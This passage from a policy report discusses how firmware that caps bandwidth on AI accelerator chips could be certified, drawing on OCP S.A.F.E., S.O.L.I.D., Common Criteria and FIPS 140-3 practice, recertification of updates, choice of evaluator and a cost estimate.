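| Grounds for withdrawal | A way to exceed the cap; a chip with these hashes that exceeds it; a leaked signing key; false information from the vendor |

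The certificate's entry on methods has to be specific, because "tested" and "formally verified" can each describe strong or weak evidence. An open finding can stay on a certificate only if it can't break the property. The public copy can give the finding's severity and leave out the details that would help an attacker. The evaluator sends those details to the regulator separately.

An expiry date forces someone to re-examine the firmware even when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Withdrawal responds to a known failure, and every verifier has to be told about it. The evaluator can publish a signed, numbered and dated list of withdrawn firmware hashes, so that verifiers can reject an out-of-date copy of the list. The regulator should decide in advance how long operators may keep running a withdrawn version, since replacing firmware on 100,000 chips takes time.

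US rules for encryption products withdraw certificates in stages. *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* (Gervis, 2025) explained that certificates under the old standard, FIPS 140-2, would become "historical" on that date, and vendors could no longer use them to support new federal purchases. A regulator could likewise stop new sales of a chip first and set a later date for the chips already in use.

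### The S.A.F.E. programme

The Open Compute Project (OCP), a consortium that develops data-centre hardware, runs the scheme closest to a property certificate. Its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme has organised independent reviews of firmware since 2023. According to a Microsoft blog post, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), data-centre companies had been hiring their own experts to audit vendors' firmware, and usually only the company that commissioned an audit benefited from it. Microsoft and Google joined OCP in setting up a review whose results everyone could use.

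Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the procedure from the side of NCC Group, one of the approved review firms:

1. The vendor hands over design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The firm checks the vendor's threat model, a description of who might attack the device and how, or writes one.
2. The firm reviews the device to an agreed depth and gives the vendor a confidential report.
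3. The vendor fixes what it chooses to fix, and the firm tests again.
4. If the vendor asks, the firm produces a short-form report. Publishing it earns the product the programme's endorsement.

The depth is one of three scopes. Tetrel's *Open Compute Project*, a page by another review firm, defines them by what an attacker can reach. Scope 1 covers everything reachable from outside the chip, such as PCIe, debugging ports and external memory. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between components inside the device, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks. A limiter on the GSP would need at least Scope 2, because other processors on the chip could overwrite its token count. The security processors that hold the attestation key would need Scope 3, because the operator has the chip in its own building. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, the service page of a third review firm, confirms that different parts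 of one device can have different scopes.

The short-form report is a signed, machine-readable file that identifies the vendor, the device and, by hash, the firmware. It scores each finding but omits the names of functions and modules to protect the vendor's code. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* uses the same file format, CoRIM, for the permitted hashes of the company's network cards. A verifier could therefore take a hash from an attestation report and look up both the vendor's approval and an outsider's review.

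In October 2023, Intel was planning to demonstrate a machine whose attestation used S.A.F.E. reports, and AMD had already prototyped a short-form report for its MI300X AI accelerator. The format was still a draft standard in July 2026, when *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) reached its eleventh numbered revision.

S.A.F.E. reviews don't end in a pass or fail. A review firm can refuse to issue a short-form report if the vendor withheld too much information, but a product with unfixed flaws can still earn the endorsement once its vendor publishes the report. This suits a cloud company whose security staff can read the scores and decide whether to buy, but a regulator needs a yes or no about one property. A bigger problem is that the vendor controls publication, so if a chip has no report, a regulator can't tell whether nobody reviewed it or the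 review went badly.

### What S.O.L.I.D. adds

In January 2026 OCP published minimum requirements for devices, called Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices, or S.O.L.I.D. Vendors declare which requirements they meet, and the review firm checks the declaration during a S.A.F.E. review. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* gives examples, and several would save the evaluator of a bandwidth cap some work:

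- The device must refuse to go back to older firmware.
- A root of trust must measure the firmware and report the result through a standard attestation protocol.
- The root of trust must have protections against induced faults and against attacks that read secrets from timing or power use.

These requirements support the claim that a chip runs the firmware with hash H. None of the article's accelerator categories covers limits on what the chip's owner may do with it. The requirements are also negotiable. If a device misses one, the reviewer records whether it is still secure. For a certified cap, some gaps, such as missing rollback protection, should rule out a certificate.

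To cover a governance property, a S.A.F.E. report would need to state the property, its assumptions and a verdict. The threat model would have to treat the operator as an attacker, and the scoring would have to change to match. S.A.F.E. scores most findings with CVSS, a general scale for the severity of software flaws, which scores a flaw lower if only an administrator can exploit it. But in governance, the administrator is the person who would lift the cap. The evaluator would also have to file every result with the regulator, including the bad ones, and be able to withdraw a result later.

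### Common Criteria, FIPS 140-3 and the queue

Under Common Criteria, a vendor could already put the bandwidth cap in its security target, the statement of what its product does, because the target can include requirements written for that product alone. The laboratory then decides whether the product passes or fails. But the vendor also writes the assumptions, so a certificate at a high level such as EAL5 may cover a narrow claim in an unrealistic setting. A regulator would do better to write the security target and require every vendor to use it.

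FIPS 140-3, the US and Canadian standard for encryption modules, shows how long a government's final check can take. Laboratories accredited by the US government test each module, and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) reviews their reports. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a page the US standards institute updated in November 2026, counts over 1,000 active modules. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a validation can easily exceed $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months.

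Much of that time is spent waiting for a reviewer. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the security engine on Amazon's Nitro card shows 377 days on the programme's list up to June 2026, 301 of them waiting for a reviewer to start. For an Intel network module, sec-certs shows 341 days up to May 2026, 250 of them waiting. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the programme assigns the report to a reviewer "as resources become available" after the laboratory pays a fee. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that only about 15 people worked on them.

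The wait used to be longer. The consultancy Corsec, in *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, put it at 728 days in the month when the programme announced interim certificates. Lawlor thinks that 2024 measure did little to help. In May 2026, Archer (2026) reported in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that the programme had spent the past year working to shorten the backlog. Archer's employer sells such modules, but the two records both show that the wait has fallen to about a year.

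Even a year's wait for certification is too long for accelerator firmware. The OpenSSL project released version 3.5 of its encryption library, with algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, in April 2025. The FIPS certificate for that version followed about 19 months later, and customers then had to wait for their own suppliers to include the certified version (Hurst 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). If a vendor released accelerator firmware every month, a certificate that took 19 months would cover a version 19 releases behind the current one.

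### Deciding what an update changes

How often accelerator firmware changes depends on what counts as a change. NVIDIA updates several driver branches in parallel, so new GSP firmware files appear many times a year. An evaluator can count how many differ by hashing the firmware in successive driver packages. That count still overstates the recertification work, because a build that stores its own version number gets a new hash even when its code has not changed.

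S.A.F.E. and Common Criteria both allow partial re-examination after an update. Under S.A.F.E., the vendor gives the review firm the differences between the new release and the endorsed one, and the firm concentrates on the changes and their side effects. IOActive expects this to take 75 to 90 per cent less code-reading effort than the first review. IOActive sells the service, but the saving is plausible for a large program with small updates. Under Common Criteria, the vendor writes an analysis of the update's impact. The certifying agency can extend the certificate if it agrees that the changes are minor, while major changes go back to the laboratory.

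Leaving this judgement to the vendor would be risky for a bandwidth cap. Suppose an update improves performance by letting the power-management firmware raise the clock speed under load. The programmers didn't touch the limiter and might honestly call the change minor, although a faster clock could raise the cap. The evaluator can catch this by using the list of everything that can change the outcome:

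1. Rebuild the old and new versions from source and confirm that both match the shipped files.
2. Compare the two binaries function by function, ignoring addresses. Comparing only the source would miss changes that come from a new compiler.
3. Have a program list again everything that supplies a value to the limiter, can write to its memory or can open a link. Any new entry needs an explanation.
4. Match each changed function against the list, and choose the amount of work accordingly.

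| What the update changes | What the evaluator repeats |
|---|---|
| Only version numbers and dates | The rebuild and the automated test plan |
| Code that a proved separation keeps away from the limiter | The same, plus a check that the separating code and its settings are unchanged |
| Code that can write to the limiter's memory, or that controls the clock or the links | A review of the changed code and everything that uses it; the affected proofs |
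| The limiter itself or the compiler | The full review of the limiter, its proof and the tests for concealed behaviour |
| The chip model or the routes by which data can leave | Everything, beginning with the list |

The second row gives a vendor another reason to move the limiter into a small, separate core, because without that core almost every update falls into the third row.

Partial re-examination becomes less reliable as releases accumulate. Reviewers compare each release only with the one before it, so they can miss changes that look harmless individually but together break the certified property. The evaluator should therefore also compare each release with the last fully examined version, and repeat the full examination at intervals.

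Microsoft provides a precedent for making this compulsory. It signs the start-up software that other companies write for PCs, and many PCs refuse software without that signature. Pratishtha (2025) announced in *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates* that from October 2025 these companies would need an annual security audit by a firm that Microsoft had approved. According to IOActive, the audit is a S.A.F.E. review of Scope 1 or higher, and a vulnerability or major code change means the next audit comes sooner. Microsoft can enforce this rule because it controls the signing key. A regulator could do the same by requiring chips to accept only updates that carry its signature as well as the vendor's.

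### Urgent patches

Urgent updates are the hardest to handle. Suppose somebody discovers that one customer of a shared GPU can read another's data, and the vendor has a patch ready in three days. Until the evaluator finishes checking it, operators must either leave the flaw unpatched or give up the certificate, as Patel notes. A rule that penalises operators for installing the patch makes data centres less safe and gives operators good reason to resent certification.

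The regulator can avoid this with a provisional certificate, valid for perhaps 30 days. The evaluator would issue it within a day or two if the rebuilt file matches, the automated tests pass and nothing on the list has changed. If the patch fixes a hole in code on the list, the old certificate is also in doubt, because an attacker might use the hole to break the cap. A provisional certificate for the patched version therefore gives up little assurance. The evaluator would still have to read the changed code before issuing it, since a patch can switch off a protection, as Huawei's did.

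A dishonest vendor could exploit this route by labelling every release urgent. The regulator can limit provisional certificates to two or three a year, and can withdraw a vendor's right to use them if a provisional version later fails its full examination.

### Who should evaluate

The vendor knows the code best and can examine each release on the day it builds it. But it loses sales if a release fails, and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests showed that a manufacturer may rig tests of its own products. The vendor's signed statement can still supplement an outside evaluation.

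A paid laboratory is formally independent of the vendor, but under S.A.F.E. the vendor chooses it from an OCP-approved list, commissions the work and decides whether to publish the result. Alfredo Pironti, a director at IOActive, argues that a report "is only worth the reputation behind it". Their reputation gives laboratories a reason to be honest when their readers are cloud companies, which suffer if the firmware has flaws. The reason is weaker for a bandwidth cap, because a buyer gains from a certified chip whose cap doesn't work.

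Changing who chooses and pays the laboratory can help. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. The researchers tested the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most, but a chip regulator could adopt all of them. Repeating a whole evaluation would be expensive, but a second laboratory could redo randomly chosen parts.

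A government agency doesn't depend on the vendor's fees, but it may be lenient with a national champion or keep a flaw secret for its intelligence service to use. It may also have too few staff, as the FIPS queue shows. An agency can reduce its workload by having laboratories do the examination and then reviewing their reports, but the FIPS programme already does this and still takes about a year.

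Two countries that distrust each other would need a joint body or two separate evaluations. The United States and Canada run the FIPS programme jointly, but they are close allies. Members of the Common Criteria recognition arrangement generally accept each other's certificates only up to EAL2, and China is not a member. In a joint body of rivals, either side could delay a certificate to hurt the other's chip industry, or use its access to copy designs. The treaty could set a deadline for each evaluation and require a side that refuses a certificate to name a specific finding that both sides can check. The certificate would take effect only with a separate signature from each side.

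For a domestic rule, the best compromise seems to be a laboratory that the regulator assigns and pays from a levy on vendors. For a treaty, using two teams that work from the same material costs about twice as much, but neither government has to trust the other's verdict.

### A plan for the example limiter

Published figures give only a rough idea of how much work a first certificate takes. IOActive's *OCP Certified Assessor* puts an initial S.A.F.E. assessment at a few weeks to a couple of months but doesn't give the size of the team. The plan below assumes one chip model, a 300-line limiter, and a vendor that supplies all the source code and a reproducible build.

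| Stage | Person-days | Basis of the estimate | Claim it would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the property and assumptions | 10 | Judgement | None about the chip, but the claim is now precise enough to test |
| 2. Rebuild the firmware | 15 | Judgement; Huawei's centre needed years without a reproducible build | This source code produces the file with hash H |
| 3. List everything that can change the outcome | 60 | Judgement: twice the Caliptra review, for a larger and less documented chip | These are the known routes and inputs |
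| 4. Read the limiter and all code on the list | 200 | The Huawei centre's staff time per evaluation in 2018 | Reviewers found no way past the cap in this code |
| 5. Prove the limiter's bound | 40 | Between 9 days at the rate of the xv6 proof and 150 at that of seL4 | The limiter never releases more than the cap allows, if the assumptions hold |
| 6. Test chips under load and interruption | 40 | Judgement, including time to build the instruments | These chips kept to the cap in these conditions |
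| 7. Look for concealed behaviour | 30 | Judgement; a 30-day run also needs 5,760 chip-hours | No unexplained input reaches the limiter, and disguised workloads met the same limit |
| 8. Write the report and have a second team check it | 20 | Judgement | The certificate as written |

The total is 415 person-days, or nearly two years of one person's work. At an assumed $2,000 a day, it would cost about $830,000, roughly four times ABI Research's lower figure for a FIPS validation. The largest entry is the least certain. The Huawei centre's 38 staff completed 42 evaluations in 2018, or about 200 working days per evaluation, but some staff presumably did no evaluations, and the products differed greatly in size. The 30-day Caliptra review was too short even for a much smaller program.

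Doing the stages in this order saves money when something is wrong. Stage 3 would reveal the unmeasured memory that can override R, and the evaluator would send the design back before anyone spent 200 days reading code. If stage 2 fails, the evaluator can continue with the binary alone, but stage 4 would take much longer, so the vendor might prefer to repair its build process. Stages 5 and 6 can run at the same time, because the tests supply the hardware measurements that the proof assumes.

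If the evaluator stops early, the certificate should claim only what the finished stages support. After stage 4, for example, it could state that reviewers had read the listed code and found no way to bypass the cap, but it could not use the word "enforces".

Updates would soon take more work than the first certificate if each needed all eight stages. Twelve releases a year would take 4,980 person-days, the work of about 23 people. The total would fall to 581 person-days, which three people could manage, if eight releases changed nothing on the list and took two person-days each, three needed a partial review of 50 person-days each, and one got the full examination. The 50 person-days come from the cautious end of IOActive's forecast, applied to stage 4. The split between releases is a guess, and the real one will depend on how well the vendor isolates the limiter. Yearly field tests of randomly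 chosen chips would add the roughly 300 person-days estimated earlier.
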